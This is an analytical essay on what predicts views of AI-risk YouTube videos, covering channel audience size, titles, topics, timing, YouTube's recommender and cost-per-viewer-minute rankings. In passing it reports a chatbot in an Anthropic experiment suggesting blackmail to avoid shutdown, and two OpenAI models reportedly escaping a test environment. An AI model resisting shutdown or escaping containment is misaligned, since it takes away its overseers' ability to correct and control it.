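The record of AI risk videos partly supports forecasting views from audience size. Sponsored videos on large channels have drawn far more views than the sponsor's own uploads or its collaboration with a small creator. But two videos drew about 10 million views each, one on a brand-new channel and the other on a channel that had 73,400 subscribers about a month before the video's release.

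Nobody publishes a full list of these videos, so the counts come mainly from people who made them, paid for them or tried to compare them. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) gives results for the 80,000 Hours channel, whose video programme Messinger runs. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) covers several smaller creators. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Austin, 2025) ranks channels by viewing time per dollar, and in the comments creators and readers corrected its figures or added to them. ControlAI's figures come from The Philadelphia Inquirer. A dash in the table means there is no published figure.

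| Video | Subscribers at release | Channel's usual views | Views (date of count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's own channel, all videos from 2025 and 2026 | – | – | just over 8,000 in total (Apr 2026) |
| Siliconversations for ControlAI, May 2025 | – (small channel) | – | 80,000 at most (Sept 2025) |
| Rational Animations for ControlAI | – | about 500,000 (rough estimate) | 1.4 million (Sept 2025) |
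| Unnamed channel for ControlAI, 2025 | – | – | 1.6 million (Apr 2026) |
| SciShow for ControlAI | – | – | 1.8 million (Apr 2026) |
| AI in Context, first video, July 2025 | almost none | none | 8.9 million (Dec 2025), 10 million (Mar 2026) |
| AI in Context, second video, October 2025 | over 150,000 | one earlier video, over 5 million | 2.7 million (Dec 2025), 3 million (Mar 2026) |
| AI in Context, third video, March 2026 | about 250,000 (estimate) | two earlier videos, 3 and 10 million | over 1 million (May 2026) |
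| Species, 11 videos from 2025 | 73,400 at most | median 300,000 | 16,000 to 2.9 million (about Aug 2025) |
| Species, "attempted murder" video, October 2025 | about 73,000 | median 300,000 | 10 million (Apr 2026) |
| *Writing Doom*, a short film by Suzy Shepherd, 2024 | – | – | 507,000 (Sept 2025) |
| The Inside View, a 12-minute YouTube video | – | – | 40,000 (Sept 2025) |
| The Inside View, most viewed TikTok clip | – | – | 1.4 million (Sept 2025) |
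| Future of Life Institute, three videos on autonomous weapons and nuclear war | – | – | about 12 million in total (Sept 2025) |
| Future of Life Institute, all podcast episodes | – | – | about 1 million in total (Sept 2025) |
| Mithuna Yoganathan, video on an AI scenario | – | – | 8.1 times the channel's average (Dec 2025) |
| Trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc* | – | – | 5.8 million (Apr 2026) |

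The gaps are a problem because a forecast would use the two middle columns. The counts also come from videos of different ages. Even so, views varied widely within the Future of Life Institute's channel. Three videos drew about 12 million of its 17 million views, while the whole podcast drew about a million.

### Sponsored videos and their host channels

The SciShow episode had about 225 times as many views as everything on ControlAI's own channel combined. The gap mostly reflects SciShow's existing audience, so it doesn't help a sponsor choose between two established creators.

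For that choice, the fair baseline is the host channel's usual view count. If SciShow's episodes usually get 1.8 million views, a forecast from its record would have been exactly right. If they usually get 600,000, the AI episode got three times the usual number. ControlAI's comparison would be the same in both cases.

Two comments on Abramovitch and Austin's analysis allow a rough estimate of Rational Animations' average views. One reader calculated that the channel had drawn about 5 views per dollar spent, and another put its costs at about $100,000 per video. That works out to about 500,000 views per video, though the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The ControlAI collaboration got nearly three times that many. The typical video probably gets fewer views than the average, in which case the collaboration beat it by even more. The unnamed collaboration with 1.6 million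 views may be the ControlAI video, counted seven months later.

The best evidence that audience size predicts reach comes from comparing ControlAI's collaborations, which share a sponsor and a cause. Siliconversations was a relatively unknown channel in May 2025, when it showed viewers how to email their representatives with ControlAI's tool. Trazzi credits that video with at most 80,000 views, while the collaboration with Rational Animations, a much bigger channel, had about 18 times as many. But the Siliconversations video led to more than 2,000 emails, and Trazzi understood from people at both organisations that the Rational Animations video led to far fewer.

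In each of these cases, the larger channels reached more people. This fits the Twitter research, in which audience and past results accounted for part of the variation in reach. But there are only three or four collaborations here, and they differed in script and format as well as audience.

### One channel's ordinary results

Most published figures are for hits, but a copy of the Species channel page from about late August 2025, when the channel had 73,400 subscribers, also shows ordinary results and failures.

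| Species video | Age when counted | Views |
|---|---|---|
| The Insane True Story of a Rogue AI | 7 months | 16,000 |
| 2025: The Year AI Became Self-Aware | 6 months | 27,000 |
| Researchers caught two AIs speaking in symbols | 6 months | 21,000 |
| Researchers Caught Their AI Model Trying to Escape | 5 months | 79,000 |
| Why Everyone Suddenly Believes in AGI by 2029 | 4 months | 670,000 |
| You Have No Idea How Terrified AI Scientists Actually Are | 3 months | 320,000 |
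| AI 2027: A Realistic Scenario of AI Takeover | 2 months | 2,860,000 |
| The Dark History of Sam Altman | 2 months | 220,000 |
| How AI Takeover Could Happen In 2 Years | 1 month | 610,000 |
| How AI Could Cause the 7th Mass Extinction | 1 month | 300,000 |
| It Begins: AI Is Now Improving Itself | 13 days | 380,000 |
| The Self-Replicating Army | 3 days | 30,000 |

One video had 52% of the views. None of the four oldest videos had reached 80,000 views, despite having had the most time to collect them, while each of the next seven had at least 220,000. The channel presumably had fewer subscribers when it released the oldest videos, so the pattern could mean that a larger audience brings more views, but it fits equally well with popular videos bringing in subscribers. Species had about a third of 220,000 subscribers in August, so most of the views on its more popular videos probably came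 from people who didn't subscribe to the channel.

Those seven videos allow a forecast for the next one. The natural logs of their views have a standard deviation of 0.85, not far from the 1 assumed earlier for a single channel. With so few videos, the 90% range has to allow for uncertainty about both the centre and the spread:

range = centre × e^(±t × s × √(1 + 1/n))

Here s is 0.85, n is 7, and t is 1.94, which replaces the bell curve's 1.645 because there are only seven observations. Averaging the logs gives a centre of about 510,000 views, so the range is roughly 90,000 to 3 million.

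On 1 October 2025, according to socialdiscovery.app's *Species*, the channel released a video about an AI that "attempted murder" to avoid being shut down. The video flopped before its creator changed the title, but by April 2026 it had 10 million views, more than three times the top of that range. Treating 0.85 as the exact spread would have put the chance of 10 million views at about 1 in 4,000. Allowing for the small sample raises it to about 1 in 115. The comparison slightly exaggerates the surprise, because the earlier videos would have gained more views by six months.

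### A new channel with 10 million views

AI in Context is the clearest counterexample to predicting a video's reach from subscriber numbers. When it released *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* in July 2025, it had only a short trailer on its page. The 34-minute video retells *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly and may wipe out humanity. Messinger writes that the team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views.

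The video got nearly 2 million views in its first week, according to 80,000 Hours, which was about 40 times the top of the forecast. It had 8.9 million by late December, and Messinger and Floyd (2026) announced in *New Video* in March that it had recently passed 10 million.

The second video, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", came out on 2 October 2025. By then the channel had more than 150,000 subscribers, over three times as many as the main 80,000 Hours channel. In September, Messinger had warned in a comment on Abramovitch and Austin's analysis that one big video was a poor guide to the next and that people should expect "a lot of regression to the mean". By late December the second video had 2.7 million views, about 30% of the first video's total, though the first had been out for three months longer. It passed 3 million by March.

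The third video, released on 10 March 2026, explains the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The first two videos had brought in about 247,000 subscribers by December, so the third probably started with at least that many. 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026), a job advertisement from May, describes the channel's three videos as "all with 1M+ views". The third could therefore have had any number of views from 1 million up after about two months.

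The channel's most viewed video is the one it released with almost no subscribers. Three videos are too few to suggest that having subscribers reduces views. More likely, the first video's view count was so extreme that the next was almost certain to be lower, even with a larger audience. Subscribers may also have helped the later videos, but nobody knows how many views those would have got without them.

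### How surprising the first result was

The surprise depends on how much spread a forecaster should have expected. On a log scale, the calculation is:

1. The midpoint of the forecast is √(15,000 × 50,000), or about 27,400 views.
2. The actual 8.9 million is about 325 times that.
3. The natural log of 325 is 5.78.
4. If log views have a standard deviation of 2, the result is 5.78 / 2, or 2.89, standard deviations above the midpoint.
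5. On a bell curve, the chance of a result at least that high is about 0.19%, or 1 in 520.

Messinger doesn't give a probability for the range. Even if the team thought there was only an even chance that the result would fall inside it, the forecast was far too narrow:

| Assumed spread around 27,400 views | Chance of at least 8.9 million |
|---|---|
| The team's range covers half of outcomes (σ = 0.89) | 1 in 20 billion |
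| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 1 in 520 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2.3, as in the YouTube genres closest to AI risk | 1 in 170 |
| Lognormal, σ = 3 | 1 in 37 |
| Power law, α = 2.1 | 1 in 1,200 |

With σ = 2, a proper 90% range around the same midpoint would have run from about 1,000 to 730,000 views. That range would have seemed useless to anyone planning a launch, and the actual view count was still twelve times its upper end.

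The midpoint itself was not obviously unreasonable. It almost exactly matched the average for the 260 pieces by the Frame Fellowship's first cohort, about 27,000 views, although many of those pieces were probably short clips. For a team with no record, results from similar creators are a sensible starting point.

But the second video suggests that the midpoint was too low for this team. If 27,400 had still been the right midpoint in October, the chance of reaching 2.7 million views would have been 1 in 90, and the chance of both videos doing as well as they did would have been 1 in 48,000. That overstates the case, because the first video brought the second an audience, and a sensible forecaster would have raised the midpoint after July. Still, the simplest explanation is that something about the team made its videos far more popular than a typical newcomer's, and that the team didn't know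 this before release. A channel's first one or two videos usually remove much of the uncertainty about how popular its later ones will be.

### The audience outside YouTube

AI in Context had almost no subscribers, but 80,000 Hours promoted its first video in a newsletter sent to 500,000 people. If 3% to 10% of them had watched, the newsletter alone would have brought in 15,000 to 50,000 views, the same range the team forecast. The team may not have reasoned this way, but its forecast was about right for an audience it already knew how to reach.

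The newsletter can't directly account for the other 8.85 million views. Even if every recipient had watched once, that would be less than 6% of all views. Messinger also reports that 4% of the first video's traffic, or about 360,000 views, came from outside YouTube. That includes views from links shared in group chats and on social media, so the newsletter's direct contribution was probably much smaller.

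The newsletter may have mattered more for getting the video started. Many of the first viewers came from it, and in the Music Lab experiment a few early choices could decide which songs other people tried. But the share of people who clicked on the video after YouTube showed it to them rose over time, which Messinger takes to mean that the strangers YouTube found liked it more than the first viewers did. Without the newsletter, YouTube might have found the same strangers a week later, or never. There was only one release, so we can't tell from the data. However, a newsletter is part of the channel's usual launch routine, and the second video did much less well, so a newsletter alone isn't enough to produce 9 million views.

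Hank Green, who has a much larger following, urged people to watch the second video twice so that YouTube would show it to more people. Messinger could see no clear effect on views, though the recommendation may have added subscribers. Posting a recommendation for another channel's video is evidently a very different way to reach Green's audience from putting a sponsored video on his own channel.

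A test of whether audience size predicts reach should therefore measure more than subscriber counts. A new channel may be run by an organisation with half a million newsletter readers, professional film crews and friends among established YouTubers, or by a student with a webcam. If both are recorded as having zero subscribers, the first channel's success will make audience look less important than it is.

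### Why a list of hits is misleading

People study AI in Context because it succeeded. A team whose first video got 20,000 views would have had less reason to publish a detailed retrospective, and fewer people would have read it. Abramovitch and Austin found channels partly by asking people which AI safety communicators came to mind, which favours those who have already reached many people. One commenter, Jamie Harris, pointed out that judging YouTube outreach as a whole would also mean counting efforts that collapsed or never attracted much interest.

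The first video's 1-in-520 result would be remarkable if the video had been chosen in advance, but less so if it was the best of many. Frame's first cohort had 260 pieces. If that many videos each had a 1-in-520 chance of beating their forecast 325-fold, the chance that at least one did would be 39%.

A list of only widely viewed videos also hides the effect of audience size. Suppose audience size accounts for half of the variance in log views, the standard deviation of log views (σ) is 2, and the median video gets 100,000 views. R² is 0.5 among all videos but about 0.15 among those with more than a million views. A video from a small channel has to be exceptionally lucky or appealing to get onto such a list, while one from a large channel needs much less help. Small channels on the list look almost as promising as large ones because the many small channels whose videos got too few views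 are missing.

The ControlAI figures may be biased the other way. ControlAI's chief executive was explaining why the organisation pays creators, and so had good reason to compare its best collaborations with its own nearly empty channel. The comparison omits the Siliconversations video, which had far fewer views, although The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes its title.

AI in Context and Species show that a video can reach 10 million views without a large subscriber base, so a funder who rules out small channels entirely will miss some hits. But this selected sample can't be used to estimate the odds that the next new channel will do the same, because nobody has counted the new channels that tried. The count would also need to be large, since one success in 20 launches would be consistent with a true success rate between about 0.1% and 25%.

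### What a proper dataset would contain

A fair test would start from a list of videos drawn up before anyone knew the results. Funders are in the best position to make one, because they know what they paid for. The Future of Life Institute's 30 funded projects, every ControlAI sponsorship and all 260 pieces from Frame's first cohort would be a good beginning, as long as the failures stayed in. For each video, the dataset would need:

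- the channel's subscribers on the day of release, which copies in the Internet Archive can sometimes supply for older videos
- the median views of the channel's previous ten or twenty videos at the same age
- the size of any newsletter, partner channel or paid promotion behind the launch
- a forecast made before release, with a stated probability that the result will fall inside the range
- engaged views and viewer-minutes after 7 days, 30 days and a year
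- the release date, format and length, and any later changes to the title or thumbnail

Most viewers may not see the packaging a video launched with, so later changes matter. *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* reports that the channel makes most of its thumbnails after release, and that its one pre-release test with paid advertisements was a poor guide to which thumbnails would do best.

Release dates matter because public interest in AI risk can change quickly. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a researcher's resignation post about the risk of extinction from AI, which drew more than 100 million views in September 2026. Views of a post aren't comparable with views of a half-hour video, but public interest that month was very different from what it had been in early 2025. If channels also grew over that period, anyone using a dataset without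 release dates would attribute views that came from the news to the channels' larger audiences.

The dataset wouldn't have to be enormous. If audience size truly explained 34% of the variance in log views, as audience and past success together did for individual Twitter users, a sample of 50 unrelated videos would give an R² between 0.13 and 0.55, and a sample of 200 would give one between 0.23 and 0.45. Videos from the same channel tend to do similarly well, so 200 videos from ten channels would be much less informative than 200 from a hundred channels.

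## Title, topic, timing and recommendation

Audience size is a limited predictor partly because most viewing on YouTube starts with a recommendation. In January 2018, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said 70% of watch time came from recommendations, according to Quartz's *YouTube's recommendations drive 70% of what we watch*. That figure is nearly nine years old, but YouTube wrote in 2021 that recommendations led to more viewing than subscriptions or search. A video's title, topic and timing therefore matter largely because they affect how strangers respond when YouTube recommends it.

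### How YouTube chooses whom to show a video

YouTube makes a separate list of recommendations for each person, mainly for the home page and the "Up Next" panel beside a playing video. He, Heldt and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, describe the main stages:

1. Candidate generation cuts billions of videos down to a shortlist. One model uses roughly the last 100 videos a person watched, other facts about the person and the video now playing to predict what the person will watch next.
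2. Ranking puts the shortlist in order. The ranking model that Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019) describe in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* balances several goals at once, because the video people are most likely to click isn't always the one they will like most.

An older YouTube ranking model combined clicks and watch time by using weighted logistic regression to predict watch time, according to *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a summary of a paper by YouTube engineers. The model weighted each click by the minutes watched and counted each showing without a click once. Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times, and 50 people click and watch for 10 minutes each. The odds are 500 to 950, or 0.53, close to the true average of 0.5 minutes per showing. If a more exciting title doubles the clicks but people leave after two minutes, the odds fall to 200 to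 900, or 0.22.

YouTube has since added measures of viewer satisfaction. It asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counts time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime", and uses a model to predict the ratings of people who don't answer. A title that attracts viewers who won't like the video can therefore reduce its reach.

One recent change may help unknown channels. A recommendation model from He and colleagues, adapted from Google's Gemini language model, identifies each video by its content, while the older model they compared it with had to learn a separate entry for each video. The new model spread 95% of its long-video recommendations across 2.6 times as many different videos as the older one, and 95% of its Shorts recommendations across 13 times as many. Those videos don't necessarily come from more channels, but a system that matches videos to viewers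 by content depends less on who uploaded them.

YouTube also demotes what it calls borderline content, such as conspiracy theories. Some supporters of AI in Context wondered whether YouTube was limiting the channel's second video, which covered a chatbot that called itself MechaHitler. Messinger called the evidence mixed. The video didn't appear on YouTube's "hype" leaderboard despite having enough votes, but its ratio of comments to views looked normal.

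### What subscriber counts can still predict

Subscriptions are one of many signals that YouTube uses to choose recommendations. YouTube says on its help pages that people subscribe to dozens of channels on average, often including ones they no longer watch. It also says that it uses fresh data for each video instead of past results. If so, a video that does badly needn't hurt the channel's next one, and a successful video helps mainly by bringing in viewers who come back.

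Copies of the same video provide the best evidence that an uploader's following matters apart from content. *The Untold Story of the Clones* (Borghol, Ardon and colleagues, 2013) found 1,761 videos in 48 groups of near-identical copies. An uploader's follower count explained 40% of the variation in views after six months, and follower count and content together explained 58%. Content and the uploader's age together explained 25%, so content alone explained at most 25% and follower count added at least 33 percentage points.

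That probably overstates what a producer could have predicted, because Borghol and colleagues measured followers when they collected the data, and by then some people may have followed an uploader after seeing the video. The data also date from 2010 and 2011, before YouTube added watch time to its recommendations. But every group contained something that many people had thought worth copying, so the content may have varied unusually little.

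AI in Context's first two videos suggest that new subscribers added few early views. In the comments on Messinger and Floyd's launch post, *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi* (2025), a colleague reported that the first video got 7,000 views in its first 11.5 hours and the second got 9,800. The channel had grown from almost no subscribers to more than 150,000 between the two. The first video still ended up with over three times as many views as the second. The newsletter and other promotion complicate the comparison, but most of the 150,000 subscribers clearly didn't watch the second video in its first 11.5 hours.

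A sponsor could instead ask how many regular viewers a channel has. YouTube defines these as people who watched at least once a month for more than six months of the past year, according to PPC Land's *YouTube finds no link between upload breaks and view counts*. This number excludes subscribers who have lost interest, but it doesn't help with new channels or predict how many strangers will click on a particular video.

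### The "murder" title

Drew Spartz of Species told a gathering of creators in Berkeley that one of his videos flopped until he replaced the word "blackmail" in its title with "murder", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The video was about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down, and Spartz took "murder" from a detail deep in the research paper. The video then got 10 million views. Its title in a listing of Species videos is now "It Begins: An AI Literally Attempted Murder To Avoid Shutdown".

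Even a small improvement to a title could plausibly have a very large effect on a video's reach, especially if the video is already close to spreading on its own. Suppose every 100 views lead YouTube to show a video to enough new people to bring 90 more. The first 1,000 views then lead to a total of 10,000. If a better title raises clicks by 10%, every 100 views bring 99 more, and the total becomes 100,000. But if every 100 views had originally brought only 50 more, the same improvement would raise the total from 2,000 to about 2,200.

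Still, this is one creator's account, and there was no control, so we can't know how the video would have done under its old title. The published account omits the date of the change and the number of views before it, and leaves open whether Spartz also changed the thumbnail. Creators usually change titles when a video is doing badly, and some of those videos would have recovered anyway. Creators are also more likely to tell an audience about a change that preceded 10 million views than about one that had no effect.

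The new title also describes the experiment differently. YouTube advises creators to avoid sensational titles that misrepresent a video. A funder who wants viewers to understand AI risk should check whether the video's content justifies the word "murder", even if the title attracts many clicks.

### What YouTube's tests can establish

A creator can get better evidence by testing several titles at the same time. YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails* describes a tool that compares up to three titles, thumbnails or combinations of both. Creators can use it on new or existing long videos, but not on Shorts, and a test can take up to two weeks. YouTube shows the versions to different viewers over the same period and chooses the one with the largest share of watch time. If no version is clearly better, YouTube reports that they performed the same or that the result is inconclusive.

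Running the versions at the same time removes the main problem with Spartz's comparison, because they all benefit if the topic is suddenly in the news. But Spartz may not have had this option. According to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Title A/B Testing Rolls Out Globally To Creators*, only a select group could test titles before the general release in December 2025, about ten weeks after his video.

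Small channels often can't get a clear result from a title test. Suppose that 5% of people click on one title and 5.5% on another. Detecting that difference four times out of five, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about 31,000 showings of each title, which would bring about 3,300 views. If the rates were 5% and 10%, about 430 showings of each would be enough. YouTube's test compares watch time, which varies more than clicks do, so it needs more data than this. YouTube warned creators in 2024 that not every test would end in a statistically significant result, especially on channels with few views.

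Even a clear winner leaves three things unknown:

- **Total reach.** The test measures which version gets more watch time from the people who see it, and it doesn't show how many more people YouTube would have reached with one title from the start.
- **Later viewers.** Early showings go mostly to people who know the channel, and later ones include more strangers, who may prefer a different title.
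- **Other videos.** A word that works for one story may do nothing for the next.

The second problem affects AI in Context's method because many of the people in its launch-day tests already follow the channel, though the team reduces this problem by testing for days. Each test runs for about six hours, because the numbers often shift between the third hour and the sixth and then settle, according to *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*. Messinger calls the testing "crucial" to the first video's success. That may be right, but the published figures don't show how much the winning versions improved on the originals.

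### How much of a hit belongs to its topic

AI in Context's first video retold the *AI 2027* scenario, and Messinger thinks the topic was probably a major factor in its success, because other channels' videos about it also did unusually well. The BBC World Service had an outlier success with the topic, and the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan got 8.1 times her average. Species's *AI 2027* video had 2.86 million views in August 2025, 8.2 times the median of the six other videos that had done well in the preceding months.

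Comparing each video with others on the same channel removes most of the effect of audience size. If the topic also multiplied AI in Context's views by eight, the same team would have got about 1.1 million views with an ordinary topic, which is still 40 times the midpoint of its forecast. On a log scale, the topic would explain about 36% of the gap between the forecast and the result. The team's skill, its promotion, luck and a forecast that was too low would explain the rest.

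The true effect of the topic is probably smaller than eightfold, because Messinger was looking for successes that might explain another success. If the natural logs of a channel's views have a standard deviation of 1, a video would reach 8.1 times the channel's average by chance about once in 210 attempts. If 100 channels had covered *AI 2027* and the topic made no difference, the chance that at least one of them did that well would still be 38%. Three strong results are harder to attribute to chance, but nobody has counted how many channels got weak results.

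A fair estimate would start with every video about *AI 2027* from channels with at least ten other videos. A researcher would divide each video's views by the channel's median views at the same age, then take the median of those ratios. Nobody seems to have done this, although most of the data are public.

The effect of the topic is also hard to separate from the way the video told it. *AI 2027* is a story with dates and a frightening ending, and Messinger's list of reasons for the video's success includes its story, cinematic style, presenter, graphics and opening. One video can't show which of these mattered. The team used its second video to test whether high production values, a strong story and a length of 35 to 40 minutes would work with a different subject. That video also did well, so the team could evidently succeed without *AI 2027*. But the channel had gained subscribers by then,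 and the new subject, a chatbot praising Hitler, had been a big news story.

The second video reached far fewer people than the first, even though people who were offered it were more likely to click on it, and those who clicked watched a larger share of it (35% compared with 29%). One explanation is that fewer people cared about its subject. YouTube's *Search & discovery tips* lists worldwide interest in a topic among the outside factors that limit a video's audience. Another explanation is that the first video reached many people with only a slight interest in AI, who would have lowered its averages.

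### When the public is ready to listen

Interest in a topic can also change quickly. Lichtenberg compares three researchers who left AI companies and posted warnings on X. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, reached about 1 million in 48 hours. Jacob Coxon's, on leaving Anthropic in September 2026, passed 100 million within days.

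The public mood had changed before Coxon's post. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of pacing AI development, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a test environment. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* adds that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres. But steadily growing concern can't fully explain the reach of these posts, because Sharma's came almost two years after Leike's and seems to have reached fewer people.

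The posts also differed in other ways. Coxon accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed the warning. Axios reports that his backing made the warning far more explosive. Politicians responded within about 48 hours, though this must have been partly because so many people had already seen the post.

Chance could also produce a large gap. If the natural logs of views for posts like these have a standard deviation of 2, the views of two equally promising posts will differ by a factor of 100 or more about one time in ten. Lichtenberg was explaining the most successful post after the fact, so the gap was bound to look impressive. Three posts are too few to show how much of the gap came from timing.

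The figures don't apply to video. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, and a post takes seconds to read, whereas people usually have to choose to click on a long YouTube video and then keep watching. Reposts can also spread a warning across X within hours, but YouTube says it doesn't connect viewers to videos through their social networks.

Sudden public interest probably helps videos, but mainly those that already exist or that creators can make quickly. AI in Context's first two videos took about 9 and 11 weeks to produce, so a team that started on the day of Coxon's post would have released its video in November. A creator of short clips could have responded the same afternoon. YouTube lists growing interest in a topic among the reasons an old video may suddenly get more views, so a channel with good explanations of AI risk already online can benefit from unexpected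 news.

Uploading early may also help. In Borghol and colleagues' data, the first copy uploaded had the most views in 27% of groups, compared with about 3% expected by chance. Some of that advantage came from having more time to collect views. The hour of release matters much less. YouTube says it can affect early views but has no known effect on a video's long-term performance.

### Hank Green's recommendation

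Hank Green's recommendation of AI in Context's second video brought no noticeable increase in views or subscriptions, although many commenters said they had subscribed because of him. The recommendation was unusual for Green, who Messinger notes hadn't posted about anyone else's channel in the previous year.

This rules out a huge immediate effect but not a useful one. If the post brought 20,000 people to the video, they would account for less than 1% of its 2.7 million views and could easily go unnoticed in the normal daily variation. The post may also have had effects that wouldn't appear on a graph, such as persuading another creator to take the channel seriously.

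The effect may have been small because, by YouTube's account, whether it offers a video to more people depends mostly on how the first viewers respond. A famous person's recommendation can bring in those first viewers, but the second video was already reaching many strangers without Green's help. The same recommendation might matter much more to a good video with only 500 views, much as a few early downloads mattered most when Music Lab's songs had hardly any.

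Green recommended a video, but Hubinger, in supporting Coxon, confirmed from inside Anthropic that a frightening claim was sincere, which was news in itself. A producer can ask a famous friend to share a video, but can't plan for a senior researcher to turn it into a political story.

### What a producer can know, test or only watch

| Cause | When a producer can learn about it | What the producer can do |
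|---|---|---|
| Regular audience | Before release | Check recent views and the number of regular viewers |
| Format, length and presenter | Before release | Compare the channel's earlier videos |
| Planned promotion | Before release | Check how many views past newsletters or partners brought |
| Topic | Partly before release | Compare other channels' videos on the topic with their usual views |
| Title and thumbnail | After release | Run simultaneous tests if enough people see the video |
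| Response from strangers | After release | Watch click rates and watch time among people new to the channel |
| News and public mood | Outside the producer's control | Keep older videos easy to find and be ready to make short clips |
| Competing videos | Outside the producer's control | Allow for a wide range of results |
| Changes to YouTube | Outside the producer's control | Avoid relying on old averages |
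| Unexpected endorsements | Outside the producer's control | Leave them out of the forecast |

Competition and changes to YouTube can reduce a video's reach even if the video is as good as the channel's earlier ones. YouTube warns that a video with good results may still get fewer showings when other channels' videos do better. PPC Land reports that in December 2025 YouTube cut the number of long videos in each row of its home page from six to two. Because of that change, a sponsor who relied on a channel's average from that autumn could have been disappointed in January through no fault of the creator.

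Titles and thumbnails are the cheapest factors to change, because a producer can replace them after the video is made. AI in Context aims to release its videos midweek, ideally on a Wednesday, so that staff are at work to test new titles and thumbnails over the next few days. A funder who pays for a video but not for the staff time to do this testing gives up one of the few chances to improve its reach after seeing how people respond.

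## Cost per viewer-minute when one video dominates

Staff time for AI in Context's first video cost more than the crew, studio and equipment combined. The video still cost only about $0.11 per hour watched. At the number of views its makers had forecast, it would have cost between $20 and $68 per hour watched. A channel's cost per hour can therefore depend more on whether it has had a hit than on how carefully it spends.

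### The September 2025 ranking

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen made the best-known attempt to compare AI risk channels by cost. Abramovitch recommends grants for Manifund, and Chen works there. They wanted to publish estimates of how much good a dollar does in AI safety, as GiveWell does for global health charities. Manifund had some interest in the answer, because videos are among its most popular projects and it was considering a fellowship for creators.

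Their unit was the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

QAVM = views × length in minutes × average share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give ordinary viewer-minutes. The other three are judgements:

- Qa is the value of the audience, where 1 means a person picked at random from the whole world. Most audiences should score between 1 and 10, but one made up only of the US president might score a billion.
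- Qf is how well the video gets an important message across, compared with the average Robert Miles video. If one minute of Miles is worth two minutes of another video, the other video scores 0.5.
- Qm is how closely the message matches what the funder wants people to hear, from −1 for the exact opposite to 1 for a perfect match.

If a hypothetical 20-minute video gets 100,000 views and viewers watch 33% of it on average, it has 660,000 viewer-minutes. With a Qa of 4, a Qf of 0.4 and a Qm of 0.9, the quality scores multiply to 1.44, so the video has about 950,000 QAVM. If it cost $5,000, each dollar bought about 190 QAVM.

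Abramovitch wrote a program to collect the views and length of every video on a channel, and assumed people watched 33% of each video unless the creator supplied better data. The first guess for Species was 50%, but Drew Spartz said 30% to 35% was more realistic and then sent the real figures.

The costs included the market value of unpaid work. Some came from creators and some were rough estimates.

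| Channel | Cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | $126,000 | One video: about $51,000 in direct costs and $75,000 in staff time |
| Species | $200,000 | $100,000 in spending and a year of Spartz's time |
| Cognitive Revolution, a podcast | $750,000 | Two years, before subtracting $500,000 in revenue |
| Robert Miles | $1 million | Ten years at $100,000 |
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | All grants |

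Abramovitch and Austin subtracted advertising and sponsorship revenue from costs, so a hit counts twice, by adding viewing time and by lowering the net cost. Spartz put advertising income at $3 to $10 per 1,000 views of a long video. At $5, a video with 10 million views would earn $50,000, a quarter of what Species had cost. If a channel's revenue covers all its costs, its viewing time per dollar becomes infinite and can't be used to rank it.

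Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar, or 2.5 to 5 hours. Species and Cognitive Revolution, which both earn revenue, were near the top, along with well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. For comparison, the ranking priced three other ways to buy attention:

| Method | Minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| Paying people the average global income, about $6 an hour, to watch | 10 |
| Promoting an existing YouTube video, at $0.03 for 15 seconds | 8 |
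| A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement, at $8 million for 120 million viewers | 8, or 24 QAVM with a Qa of 3 |

The first two figures don't include quality scores, so they aren't in quite the same unit as the 150 to 300. That explains only part of the gap, since Cognitive Revolution's three scores multiplied to about 2.4. More importantly, an advertiser knows roughly how many minutes a dollar will buy, while the figures for the channels come from creators who had already found an audience.

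Two weeks later, Abramovitch added the short film *Writing Doom* to the unadjusted figures and also planned to cover podcasts, books and articles. No full revision of the ranking seems to have followed.

### Disputes over the data

Michaël Trazzi, who runs the channel The Inside View and posts interview clips on TikTok, objected that the ranking should have given the clips 389 minutes per dollar instead of 18. He said the viewing time was too low by a factor of ten, and the cost should have been $8,000 for four weeks of funded work instead of $24,000.

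Abramovitch stood by the cost and raised it to $26,000, because Trazzi had posted clips for 13 weeks and was asking donors for $2,000 a week. The ranking had also counted other creators' unpaid time, which seems fair, because otherwise creators could move up just by not paying themselves. Trazzi then accepted the $26,000 for the sake of argument and divided 4.15 million viewer-minutes by it to get 160 viewer-minutes per dollar.

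Trazzi described the 18 and the 389 as QAVM, but the arithmetic fits unadjusted viewer-minutes. The two sides also disagree about the quality scores, so their results differ tenfold even when they agree on the data. Abramovitch's scores for the clips multiplied to about 0.1, which would turn 160 viewer-minutes into 16 QAVM. Trazzi's scores multiplied to 1, partly because 88% of the audience was over 25 and most of the viewing time came from clips longer than a minute.

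Trazzi also pointed out that the entry for the Future of Life Institute's podcast counted views from the institute's whole channel, most of which came from its three films on autonomous weapons and nuclear war. Abramovitch replied that the institute hadn't yet sent its data and that the entry had a wide margin of error. But the $500,000 cost looks like a budget for the podcast alone. Dividing the channel's 17 million views by that cost gives 34 views per dollar, while using the podcast's own million views gives 2.

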